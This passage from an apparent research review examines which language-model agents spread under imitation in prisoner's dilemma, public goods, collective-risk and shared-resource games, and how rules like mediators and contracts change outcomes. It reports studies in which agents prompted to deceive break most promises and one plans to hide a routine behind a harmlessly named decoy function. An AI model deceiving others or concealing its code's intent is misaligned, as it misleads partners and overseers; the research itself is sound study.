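The rule for updating the population could have produced this gap from almost identical scores. In the third phase there were four Claude agents, five each of Gemini, the Bayesian program and OpenAI's model, and one random player. Suppose the random player scored 2.00 points a move, OpenAI's model 2.88, Claude 2.90, and Gemini and the Bayesian program 2.92 each. Squaring and rounding would give Claude five copies, each of the other three main types six, and the random player one. That makes 24 agents,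 four too many, so the rule would then remove the random player and three copies of OpenAI's model, the next-lowest scorer. This leaves the exact numbers the researchers report. A lead of 0.02 points a move over OpenAI's model would have been enough, so the contest is poor evidence that forgiveness helped Claude.

Rounding can also hide differences. A type with two copies must score about 12% above average to gain a third, and about 13% below average to lose one. In the tournament with newer models and a 25% chance of ending, no type gained or lost a copy. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that this match length is an "equilibrium sweet spot", but the lack of change may only mean that all the scores fell between those thresholds. The same scores would have changed the types' shares of a population of thousands.

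### What else limits the tournaments

Each tournament ran only once, although match lengths, some of the classic strategies and the models' answers varied by chance. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), which also had language models play classic strategies, repeated every pairing 20 times to average out this variation. A difference of one copy between Gemini and OpenAI's model therefore means very little. The write-up's text also disagrees with its population tables in two places. According to the text, OpenAI's older model lost ground in one tournament, but the table shows no loss. The text also has Gemini finishing another tournament with four copies, while the table shows three.

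The classic strategies made up 20 of the 24 agents at the start, so the models' scores mostly reflect how well they did against these programs. Seven of the ten classic strategies always open with cooperation, and none always defects, which gave Gemini many partners to exploit in the short matches. Gemini cooperated most in the final tournament, where most of its opponents were other language models or the Bayesian program.

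Squaring the scores made the population change faster than ordinary proportional copying would have. This matters much more for estimating how quickly users would switch than for determining which type was ahead.

Most of these objections do not undermine the takeover in short matches. One model went from 2 copies to 16, and the theory predicts a change in that direction. The results at longer match lengths are too close to rank the models.

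Any ranking of developers would also be out of date. In Affonso's tests, GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini cooperated far less than Gemini 3 Flash, which reverses the order found in 2025. The larger GPT-5.4 was in between, with a cooperation rate of 48%. Zúñiga Bolívar nevertheless cites the tournaments as independent evidence that Gemini models are aggressive and OpenAI models cooperative. That pattern may hold for strategies that models write in advance, but it does not hold for the newer models' moves in Affonso's tests.

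One Gemini trait, retaliating against defection, does seem to have lasted. In the same tests, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 84% of the time after its opponent cooperated and only 0.3% of the time after its opponent defected, so a single mistaken defection by either player can end the cooperation.

### Do models respond to match length?

A cooperative model can protect itself in short interactions only if it detects that they are short. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports that the chance of another round affects human cooperation in repeated games more than anything else, but that earlier studies found language models hardly respond to it. Tewolde and colleagues likewise found that cooperation in their repeated games barely changed with this chance.

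In other tests, some models did respond, including Gemini 2.5 Pro in those by Pal and colleagues. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) varied how much future payoffs counted in a game where agents could give to one another and gossip about who had given. Most models gave more when future payoffs counted for more, and the effect was strongest in reasoning models.

A model can also respond to the description of a game without working out what it implies. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared games of fixed length with games that could continue after any round. An instruction-tuned model with 32 billion parameters contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more in the open-ended version, while smaller models showed no difference. But in a known last round, the larger model still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. It apparently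 associated open-ended games with cooperation and did not reason backward from the last round.

Telling agents that they will meet again does not reliably make them cooperate. *Coopshift* (2026) gave models the same record of past play with one of two instructions. The first told them that this was the final round. The second told them that another round was 99% likely, that others would see their actions, and that they should maximize long-run points. The second instruction raised cooperation in a game about a shared resource. It reduced cooperation in the traveler's dilemma, where two players earn the most together if both make high claims, but each can gain by slightly undercutting the other. In the public goods game, it raised cooperation at an earlier stage of training and lowered it at a later one.

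The most dramatic change appears in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which simulated nuclear crises with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as opposing leaders. The table shows each model's wins against the other two.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Games with a deadline won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

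GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games but escalated sharply as deadlines approached in the others. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint shortly before GPT-5.2 defeated it. Other features of the scenarios with deadlines may have contributed to the escalation, and there were only 18 games between different models. Still, unlike GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2 responded to how much time was left. An operator who tests a model only in open-ended games could badly misjudge how it will act near the end of a contract.

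Payne's crisis games show which models won but not which would spread, because winning did not increase a model's share of the population. Newer models have competed for population share in other settings. Huynh and colleagues calculated shares for five models in a six-player game, and Tewolde and colleagues calculated them for six models to compare rules of interaction. Two other studies of two-player games calculate shares for different instructions given to a single model.

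### Selection among instructions when agents can read each other's code

An agent that can inspect its partner's strategy may not need a long match to find out whether the partner will cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used Kimi K2 agents whose programs could read each other's code. The agents differed only in their instructions. The payoff-maximizing type was told only to get the highest score. The cooperative type was told to maximize its score without deceiving or harming its opponent, though it could defend itself. The deceptive type was told to mislead its opponent wherever this helped, including in how it wrote its code.

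Reading the code helps only if the model understands it. In a separate test, the researchers showed models 239 strategies for the prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. Kimi K2 was right 80% of the time when it answered directly and 87% when it reasoned first. The most accurate model tested, o4-mini, reached 88%.

In the main experiment, each pair of agents wrote programs ten times in a row. Before each rewrite, an agent saw the history of the contest and its opponent's previous program. The researchers repeated this ten times for every pairing of instructions in two games, the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is their colour,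 so restraint means leaving the other player's coins alone.

Deception brought only modest gains. All three types generally earned most against the cooperative type, which the other two exploited to some extent. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often than the other types did, and only they used feints regularly, but they did not clearly outscore their opponents. One deceptive agent planned to hide a routine for predicting its opponent's next move behind a decoy function with a harmless name, but its finished program included the routine without the decoy.

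Selection favours the payoff-maximizing type in the Coin Game, while either the cooperative or the deceptive type can survive in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents' programs for the prisoner's dilemma became simpler as they settled on variants of tit for tat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the cooperative type may have survived there because such strategies are easy to write and hard to exploit. In the Coin Game, a program has to track positions and work out whether the other player could have left a coin alone, so reciprocity is harder to code. If this explanation is right, cooperative agents are at greater risk in complicated tasks, where it is hard to tell whether a partner has defected.

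Agents could read each other's code but did so less than one might expect. Their programs examined it most in the first of the ten contests and much less afterwards, when the agents could rely on what they had already seen. The setting was also unusually transparent, since commercial agents would rarely show a competitor their full strategy.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, let agents send messages instead of reading code. They gave Gemma 3 12B a neutral, a benevolent or a deceptive persona and had every pairing play 15 matches of 30 rounds with messages and 15 without. A random error reversed 10% of moves. The deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, while the neutral and benevolent ones almost always kept theirs.

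The researchers resampled the matches 2,000 times and recalculated which personas were stable, to test how much the outcome depended on luck. Without messages, a neutral population was stable in 86% of the resamples and a deceptive one in 26%. With messages, selection drove out the deceptive persona, and a benevolent population was stable in 70%. Messages probably helped honest agents by letting them explain an accidental defection and return to cooperation.

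Even with messages, the benevolent persona intended to cooperate in only about a third of rounds. In the published payoff table, two benevolent agents earn 1.90 points each per round, while two neutral agents earn 2.33 each, so a population that moves from neutral to benevolent earns less. The benevolent agents spread because they earn slightly more than the neutral ones against every type of opponent, by as little as 0.01 points in one case. An operator who copies a prompt because it sounds cooperative, or because it wins, should still check how much the copies earn when they play each other.

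## Results when models compete in groups

In a group, an agent can't retaliate against a free-rider without also hurting the contributors, so a model that gives less than its share is harder to contain than in two-player games. Two studies calculated which real models would spread in groups. Huynh and colleagues found that the lowest contributor usually loses its advantage when the population of agents that owners copy from grows, while Willis and colleagues found that selfish agents take over when more agents play in each game. These results are compatible because population size and group size have different effects.

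### A shared target and a shared risk

Huynh and colleagues used a game originally designed to study how people cooperate to prevent dangerous climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool, and everyone then sees what each player gave. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, all players keep what they have left. If it falls short, one random draw decides for the whole group, and everyone loses everything with probability p. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round.

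The study covered 3,950 games with five models, each from a different provider. In 1,500 of them, two models shared a group. In the others, copies of one model played together or a single model played with scripted partners. The table shows how each model did with its own copies.

| Model | Average given by each player (of 40) | Games that reached the target | Payoff at p = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
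| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 60 of 60 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 60 of 60 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 47 of 60 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 0 of 60 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 60 of 60 | 2.6 |

Grok's players reached the target every time, but only by giving away nearly everything they had. They ended up almost as poor as Qwen's players, who never reached the target.

Within any one game, a player who gives less finishes ahead of one who gives more, because both depend on the same pool and the same draw and differ only in what they kept. If the group reaches the target, a player who gave 2 units less finishes 2 units ahead. If the group misses it, the expected lead shrinks to 2 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of disaster. This is still positive unless disaster is certain.

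Suppose p is 0.9, five players give 20 units and the sixth gives 18. The pool holds 118 units, 2 short of the target. Each of the five has 20 units left and a one-in-ten chance of keeping them, for an expected payoff of 2.0. The sixth has 22 units left and an expected payoff of 2.2. If it had also given 20, all six would have kept 20 units for certain, so giving 18 puts it 0.2 units ahead of the others but lowers its own expected payoff by 17.8.

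If owners compare only these six agents, they will copy the low contributor. If a seventh agent that gives 20 is added and the groups of six are drawn at random, each agent that gives 20 plays one game in six without the low contributor. It earns 20 in that game, which raises its average to 5.0. The low contributor still averages 2.2, because its own shortfall affects every game it plays. In a population of 30 with one low contributor, the others average 16.9.

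### Selection in populations of six and thirty

Huynh and colleagues put their measured payoffs into the Fermi rule, with a selection strength of β = 1 per unit of payoff. In a population of six, which is a single group, Qwen had the largest long-run weight at every risk level: 89% at p = 0.1, 66% at p = 0.5 and 47% at p = 0.9. In a population of 30, Qwen had practically all the weight at the lowest risk level, and Gemini had practically all of it at the two higher levels.

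The next table compares these populations with one in which all five models have equal weight. Each entry gives the share of games that reach the target, followed by the average payoff.

| Risk | Models picked at random | Selection among 6 agents | Selection among 30 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 0.1 | 76%, 17.0 | 9%, 19.5 | 0%, 19.5 |
| p = 0.5 | 75%, 14.6 | 28%, 13.3 | 100%, 20.0 |
| p = 0.9 | 76%, 12.0 | 47%, 10.6 | 100%, 20.0 |

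At p = 0.9, selection in the population of six lowers the success rate from 76% to 47%. Both figures average how often each model succeeds with its own copies, weighted by how much of the time it makes up the whole population, so they don't cover mixed groups during a takeover. Payoff falls less than the success rate because the random mix includes Grok, whose groups always succeed but keep very little.

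At p = 0.9, the average payoffs from games between Gemini and Qwen follow the same pattern as the example with 20 and 18 units.

| Qwen seats in the group | Each Gemini player earns | Each Qwen player earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20.0 | – |
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 6 | – | 2.2 |

A single Qwen player earns slightly more than the Gemini players in its group, but less than half of what Gemini players earn without it. In a population of six, it has a 26% chance of taking over, compared with 17% if copying did not depend on the model. In a population of 30, its chance is practically zero, because most Gemini agents play in groups without it and earn more. The favoured model changes from Qwen to Gemini at seven agents when p is 0.9 and at eight when p is 0.5, which is only slightly more than the group size.

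Gemini's success at p = 0.5 depends partly on Claude Haiku 4.5. In a population of 30, a lone Gemini agent takes over from Qwen less than once in 100,000 attempts, because one player who gives exactly its share can't make up for what the others fail to give. Claude gives slightly more than its share. One Claude player among five Qwen players brought 7 of 30 groups to the target, and two Claude players brought 21 of 30. A lone Claude agent therefore takes over from Qwen 52% of the time, and a lone Gemini agent then takes over from Claude 87% of the time. Without Claude, Gemini would still have nearly all the long-run weight, but owners might wait a very long time for it to replace Qwen.

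When Huynh and colleagues resampled their games, the predicted winners stayed in first place at least 93% of the time. With selection a tenth as strong, however, GPT narrowly led the population of six at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, with about a third of the weight, while Gemini still led the population of 30. The result also depends on which models are available:

- Without Qwen, GPT wins in the population of six at all three risk levels, and in the population of 30 at p = 0.1.
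- Without Gemini, GPT wins in the population of 30 at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9.
- Removing any one of the other three models changes no winner.

Without Qwen, GPT contributes the least and so has the advantage within a single group. The population of six still earns more without Qwen at p = 0.5, at 18.5 units per player compared with 13.3 with it, because GPT's groups usually reach the target.

### When giving less is better for the group

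The success rate is a poor measure of welfare when risk is low. If nobody contributes and the probability of loss, p, is 0.1, each player has a 90% chance of keeping 40 units, for an average of 36. If the group reaches the target exactly, each player keeps 20. The two options are equally good at p = 0.5, and the group should contribute only when p is higher. Selection for lower contributions could therefore benefit a group that faces little risk.

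Qwen doesn't provide this benefit. A group whose members each give 18 units misses the target after contributing 90% of the required amount. At p = 0.1, each player's expected payoff is then 19.8 units, slightly less than the 20 from meeting the target and far less than the 36 from giving nothing. The selected populations beat the random mix at this risk level only because they exclude Grok.

None of the five models came close to the best outcome at low risk. Apart from Grok, whose giving varied for no clear reason, they gave almost the same amount at low risk (p = 0.1) as at high risk (p = 0.9). Huynh and colleagues report that in the original experiment with people, half the groups reached the target at p = 0.9 and none did at p = 0.1. Selection can only favour behaviours already present in the population, and none of the models reduced its giving when the risk was small.

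### A missed payment in the last round

Qwen's shortfall comes almost entirely from the last round. It typically contributes 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Huynh and colleagues looked at games between different models in which the pool stood at 108 after nine rounds, so the group would reach the target if everyone contributed 2 more units. Qwen contributed nothing in 92% of these decisions, Claude in 9%, GPT in 1%, Gemini in 0.1% and Grok in none.

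A shrewd free-rider would skip the payment when the others were about to cover it and pay when its own 2 units were needed. GPT behaved somewhat like this. It skipped the last payment in 53% of cases where the others' fair shares would suffice, but in only 2% of cases where its own was needed. Qwen skipped 93% of the time in both situations, so it appears to respond to which round it is and not to how much is in the pool.

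Qwen also showed little sign of pursuing an advantage when it played with scripted partners. Grouped with five players who never gave anything, it contributed about 30 units to a target that the group could not reach, while Gemini contributed about 14. A model trying to exploit others would have kept its money. Qwen's share of a single-group population still grows, because selection depends on what an agent earns, whatever the reason.

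The result is also sensitive to the prompt. The standard prompt contained two hints at an equal split. When Huynh and colleagues deleted both, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units, and its groups began to reach the target. A model that gives this much would probably lose to its partners, as Grok does. When the models were instead told, in neutral wording, that only their own cash mattered, Qwen gave 8.2 units and GPT gave 13.9. The selection results use only the standard prompt, so they don't show which model would win under either alternative.

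### Damage without a takeover

A model can make groups fail more often without spreading through the population. Groups of six Gemini players reached the target in all 60 games, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30. In a population of 30, selection would almost certainly remove that Qwen agent at the higher risk levels, but games would fail before then. If owners review their models once a year, those losses could continue for a year.

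The damage one low contributor does depends on how much the others give beyond the minimum. Groups with one Qwen player succeeded in all 30 games with five Claude players and all 30 with five Grok players, but in only 9 of 30 with five GPT players. Gemini's precision makes it the best partner for its own copies but a less reliable one in mixed groups, because a group that aims for exactly 120 units fails if any player gives 2 units too few.

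Giving more than the minimum protects the group but also benefits the low contributor. At p = 0.9, one Qwen player among five Claude players earned 20.8 units, while the Claude players earned 18.6. The first few Qwen agents in a population of Claude agents would therefore earn more than the Claude agents. As Qwen agents multiplied, more groups would contain several of them and fail, which would stop Qwen from spreading further. With the published payoffs, a large population of these two models would settle at roughly one Qwen agent in five. This estimate is rough because each mix of models was played only ten times at each risk level. The long-run weights can't show this coexistence because they assume a population of one model at a time.

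A single Grok player can get a group to a target it would otherwise miss, but it earns much less than its partners by doing so. With one Grok player among five Qwen players, 25 of 30 groups reached the target. At p = 0.9, Grok earned 8.8 units while its partners earned 13.5. An owner who compared the agents' earnings within such a group would replace Grok, even though the group needed it to reach the target.

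### Hundreds of users copying one another

Willis and colleagues studied a much larger population of 512 simulated users. Each user had a strategy that one of three models had written in advance, under either the collective or the selfish attitude, and the strategies played three games:

- In the public goods game, the group doubles all contributions and shares them equally.
- In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes, and each player who doesn't contribute keeps 1 unit.
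- In the shared-resource game, players draw on a stock that regrows. Restrained players take half as much as greedy ones, and if everybody is greedy in the first round, the stock is gone for good.

Each game lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. In each generation, every user played at least four games in randomly formed groups, then compared results with a random peer and sometimes copied that peer's model and attitude. Willis and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations for each game and group size and averaged the results from the last 100 generations.

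The table shows the most common combination of model and attitude, followed by welfare on a scale from 0% (the lowest total payoff possible in the game) to 100% (the highest).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | Selfish Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (27%); welfare 65% | Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini (65%); welfare 4% |
| Collective risk | Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini (38%); welfare 57% | Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini (80%); welfare 23% |
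| Shared resource | Collective Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (43%); welfare 91% | Selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 (38%); welfare 15% |

For groups of 64, the collective-risk game's 23% is higher than the other two results, but it is about the same as the 24% a group gets when all 64 players keep their unit. The total is lowest when 31 players contribute, one fewer than needed, because they give up their units and get nothing in return.

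In groups of 64, selfish agents across all models made up 89% of the population in the public goods game, 91% in the collective-risk game and 81% in the shared-resource game. Selfishness spread in all three games, but the leading model varied. In the shared-resource game, Gemini ran 84% of the agents when groups had four members and 19% when they had 64. A population could therefore become more selfish without any one provider's model winning everywhere.

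GPT-5.4 Mini's success is hard to predict from its behavior in small groups. In four-player tests of the public goods game, its selfish strategies contributed 9% of the time, about as often as Claude's at 8%. The models' most typical selfish strategies may explain why their results diverged in large groups. Claude's may contribute once two others have, whatever the size of the group, while GPT's contributes only if at least half of the others have contributed for two rounds in a row. If 20 of the 63 other players contribute, Claude's strategy contributes about 30% of the time and GPT's never does. Willis and colleagues also found that GPT's collective strategies were among the most cooperative, so the model that wins under a selfish prompt may be very cooperative under another.

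Agents instructed to be selfish can take over a population without lowering its welfare. When Willis and colleagues made selection four times as strong in the shared-resource game with groups of four, selfish Gemini agents reached 87% of the population, yet welfare rose to 94%. Gemini's selfish strategies often open by cooperating, and in small groups they preserved the shared resource. In groups of 64, the same increase in selection put selfish GPT agents ahead of selfish Claude agents, 61% to 29%, and welfare fell to 8%.

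These simulations leave out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and their strategies do not change once written. Willis and colleagues present them as a guide to where imitation pushes a population, and do not forecast how soon a real population would get there.

### Group size and population size

The word "larger" has opposite effects in the two studies because it refers to different numbers.

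| Study | Players in one game | Agents among which owners copy | What selection favoured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huynh and colleagues | 6 | 6 | The lowest contributor |
| Huynh and colleagues | 6 | 30 | The model that gives exactly its share, at moderate and high risk |
| Willis and colleagues | 4 | 512 | A mixture, with 18% to 56% collective agents |
| Willis and colleagues | 64 | 512 | Selfish agents, at 81% to 91% |

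A larger population helps the better contributor because owners can compare agents from failing groups with agents from successful ones. Larger groups hurt the better contributor because each player has less influence on the others and receives less of the benefit it creates. Having several groups isn't enough to offset this, since selfish agents still took over a population of 512 with groups of 64. That population was eight times the group size, compared with five times in Huynh and colleagues' larger population.

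In the public goods game, contributors lose more of each unit they give as the group grows. A contributed unit returns 2/n units to its contributor, where n is the number of players, so the contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. The group as a whole still gains one unit from each contribution. The experiment therefore can't separate the difficulty of sustaining cooperation among many players from the effect of the contributor's larger loss. A version in which the multiplier rose with group size, so that contributors always got back half a unit, would separate the two. The shared-resource game has a similar problem, since a player who takes less recovers only a small part of what it leaves.

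Willis and colleagues suggest that selection between groups sustains cooperation when groups have four members. If 40% of users have a collective agent, such an agent has a 6% chance of being grouped with three others like it, and all-collective groups can earn enough that other users copy them. In groups of 64, a collective agent has practically no chance of being grouped only with others like it.

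One of the paper's checks casts some doubt on how much this luck matters. Playing 16 games per generation instead of four averages out the luck, which should weaken selection between groups. But the share of collective agents stayed at 40% in the public goods game and fell only from 56% to 54% in the shared-resource game. Reciprocity probably explains much of this. In a group of four, one player's contribution can decide whether the other three continue, but in a group of 64, hardly anyone's strategy responds to a single player.

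The studies differ in other ways that could affect the comparison. Huynh and colleagues' target requires a full share from everybody, so a low contributor often ruins its own payoff. In Willis and colleagues' collective-risk game, contributions from half the group are enough, and a free-rider can do well as long as the others contribute. Both studies used β = 1, but their payoffs were on different scales. Willis and colleagues converted payoffs to a scale from 0 to 1, so the largest possible gap gave a user only a 73% chance of switching. In the six-player game, a gap of five units gave a 99% chance. Neither study varied group size and population size in the same game.

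An operator has to count the two numbers separately. The overloaded service described at the start is a bad case on both counts if its users compare results only with one another. They all belong to one large group, so the assistant that takes the most will look best in every comparison, even as the service slows down. Comparing results with users of a service that still runs well would reveal the harm done by overuse.

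### Newer models in the same group

The models in both studies are small or inexpensive. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) put five newer models into a single game: OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and three open models, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Each model controlled one character on a map and had to work out hidden rules over five trials, keeping notes between trials. The researchers measured what each model earned but did not let the models' shares of the population change.

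In one environment, players earn points by picking apples, which grow only while somebody cleans a river. Claude did a growing share of the cleaning over the trials, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. The models that cleaned least gained the most, and Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies. The mixed team still collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's.

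Owners who ranked the five agents by earnings would drop the one doing most of the cleaning. The river would then probably get dirtier, because DeepSeek and Qwen cleaned less and earned less as the trials went on when each played in a team of its own copies. The same conflict arose when Grok played among the Qwen players, but the models here are much more capable.

The other environment has an orchard in which apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Teams of Claude agents kept their orchard productive for much longer than other teams, although they too exhausted it in every trial. In the mixed team, Claude soon stopped holding back and wrote in one of its notes, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." The team stripped the orchard as quickly as teams without Claude, and Claude's earnings fell to the level of the others.

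The models in this orchard earned nearly the same amounts, so selection by earnings within the group would have little effect. Cooperation had already ended because the most restrained model had changed its behaviour. A calculation that assumed Claude would be as restrained as it was in self-play would have missed this change. Measuring payoffs for every mix of models, as Huynh and colleagues did, captures part of the effect, but agents that keep notes may also change from one trial to the next. Guo and colleagues used only three different maps and sets of rules for each environment, so the contrast between the two environments needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

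### Paying to keep other models running

Cooperative agents can also keep a model that uses a lot of energy in a population that would otherwise lose it. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models a budget of energy. Every token they produced used some of it, and larger models used more per token. Agents earned energy by answering exam questions and shut down when they ran out, and only a donation from another agent could revive them.

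The three smaller models had about 4 billion parameters each, and the two larger ones had 8 and 9 billion. When agents were told to maximize their own energy, none donated. The smaller models stayed active for all 30 rounds in all five runs, while the larger two shut down in every run. When agents were told to maximize the group's total energy, they donated, almost always to the larger two.

| Model | Rounds active, own energy | Rounds active, group's energy | Actions spent on donating, group's energy |
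| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

These donations kept the larger models running longer but harmed the donors. Gemma, which donated the most, shut down at least once in two of the five runs, and Qwen3.5-4B did so in one. Under the shared goal, the group also lost most of the energy donated to the two larger models, which recovered only 0.45 and 0.36 units for every unit they used.

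Both larger models needed help because they cost more to run than they earned. They could benefit without being less cooperative, and Qwen3-8B donated too. When Hansen and colleagues charged all models the same price per token, no agents shut down or donated, which suggests that the agents gave to revive others rather than to even out their wealth. Differences in running costs can therefore determine which models need help, and whether they get it can depend on a cooperative prompt.

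Nobody replaced the agents that shut down, so the experiment shows which models stay active but not a full process of selection. It is also weak evidence about how often larger systems would behave this way, because it used very small models and only five runs. Operators who fund agents from separate budgets still have reason to track transfers between agents, because an agent may survive more on what its neighbours gave it than on what it earned.

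## Choosing rules of interaction under which cooperative models win

A model's payoff depends on the rules of the game as well as on its disposition, so an operator can change which model spreads without retraining any of them. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues tested the same models in the same dilemmas under different rules. Selection led to almost universal defection when no rule was added, but to almost full cooperation under repeated play, a mediator or contracts.

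### The baseline without added rules

CoopEval tested six model configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and three other games:

- a public goods game with three players, in which the pot grows by half;
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5 and the cheaper seller takes business from the other;
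- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

Every combination of models played each game three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions. The researchers prompted each model to maximize its own points. To compare the games, they converted payoffs to a scale where 0% is what players earn if all defect and 100% is what they earn if all cooperate.

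Without an added rule, the average was 7%. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it usually kept its money. The other five configurations almost always defected. After 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics starting from equal shares, selection had eliminated GPT-4o and the average had fallen to 2%. All of that 2% came from the trust game, since the remaining configurations earned exactly the universal defection payoff in the other three games.

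In some cases, GPT-4o worked out which action was better but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable", so its cooperation may not have come from kindness.

### Playing the same partner repeatedly

Repeated play gives an agent something to lose by defecting. In CoopEval, a match had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, which means five rounds on average, and the models saw the last three rounds. The table shows the expected payoffs per match for a reciprocator, such as tit for tat, and for a model that always defects.

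| | Against a reciprocator | Against a defector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reciprocator earns | 10 | 4 |
| Defector earns | 7 | 5 |

A defector gains one point in the first round and loses one in each of the four later rounds. Reciprocators therefore spread once they make up more than a quarter of the population.

With the real models, repetition raised average welfare to 59% before selection and 99% after it. Before selection, repetition worked much better in the prisoner's dilemma (77%) than in the public goods game (33%), where retaliation also hurts contributors.

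### Showing agents each other's record

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can still deter defection if each new partner can see how an agent has behaved before. Suppose an agent gets a new partner every round and defects on a cooperator, which earns it one extra point. If its next three partners see this and defect too, it earns 1 point instead of 2 in each of those rounds. If each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or 1.95 points, which is more than the one point it gained by defecting.

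This works only if enough partners respond to the record. If only half do, a constant defector earns 3 points from each partner that ignores the record and 1 from each that responds to it. It then averages 2 points in later rounds, the same as a cooperator, and keeps the extra point it gained at the start.

CoopEval tested two versions of reputation. When agents saw their partner's recent rounds, average welfare reached 32%. When they also saw how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, it reached only 23%. In theory, the fuller record should help, because agents can use it to tell a partner that exploited a cooperator from one that punished a defector. But the evidence that it lowers welfare is weak. When CoopEval varied the length of the record and the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, the simpler version did better in three of five settings and the fuller one in two.

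The models used the records poorly in both versions. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with a partner that had no history. The effect of selection is unknown because the replicator calculations did not include reputation.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) also compares fixed with changing partners. People cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% when partners changed. Most of the open models showed no such drop. Phi's cooperation rate rose from 28% to 50% when partners changed, and Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions. However, a model that cooperates with every stranger, as Qwen did, may be easy to exploit.

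Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, cautions that CoopEval compares particular implementations of rules, not whole families of them. The agents in CoopEval had no way to agree on which defections were justified, and a reputation system that defined this for them might do better.

### Delegating to a mediator

A mediator is a third party that acts for any player who asks it to, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. In CoopEval, the models set up the mediator themselves:

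1. Each agent proposes a plan that states what the mediator will do for its clients, depending on how many players delegate.
2. The agents vote for all the plans they approve of, and the plan with the most votes wins.
3. Each agent delegates its move to the mediator or makes its own.

A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. The table shows what an agent earns under this plan.

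| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates on its own | Partner defects on its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent defects | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns more when the partner delegates too. Delegators therefore have an advantage over defectors as soon as they meet each other, whatever their share of the population. In repeated play, reciprocators have an advantage only once their share passes a threshold.

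The mediator's plan has to depend on how many players delegate. If the mediator cooperated even when only one player delegated, that player would earn 0 against a defector, just as an unconditional cooperator would. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the models' plans gave no player a reason to stop delegating if everyone else delegated. The plans were less reliable in the other two games.

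Average welfare with a mediator was 70% before selection and 100% after. Much of the initial shortfall came from GPT-4o and Qwen, which often failed to delegate even when the winning plan was sound.

### Contracts with conditional payments

Promises alone can't solve a single-round dilemma, because defecting still gives a higher payoff whatever the players have said. A contract changes the payoffs. In CoopEval, each agent proposed a payment for every action, the agents voted, and the winning contract took effect only if all players accepted it.

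Suppose a contract for the prisoner's dilemma requires a defector to give its partner 2 points. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector's 3 points become 1 and the cooperator's 0 become 2. If both defect, the transfers cancel out.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| Agent defects | 1 | 1 |

Cooperating now earns one point more in either case. Any payment above one point makes cooperating the more rewarding choice. The contract creates no new points, since one player receives what the other pays.

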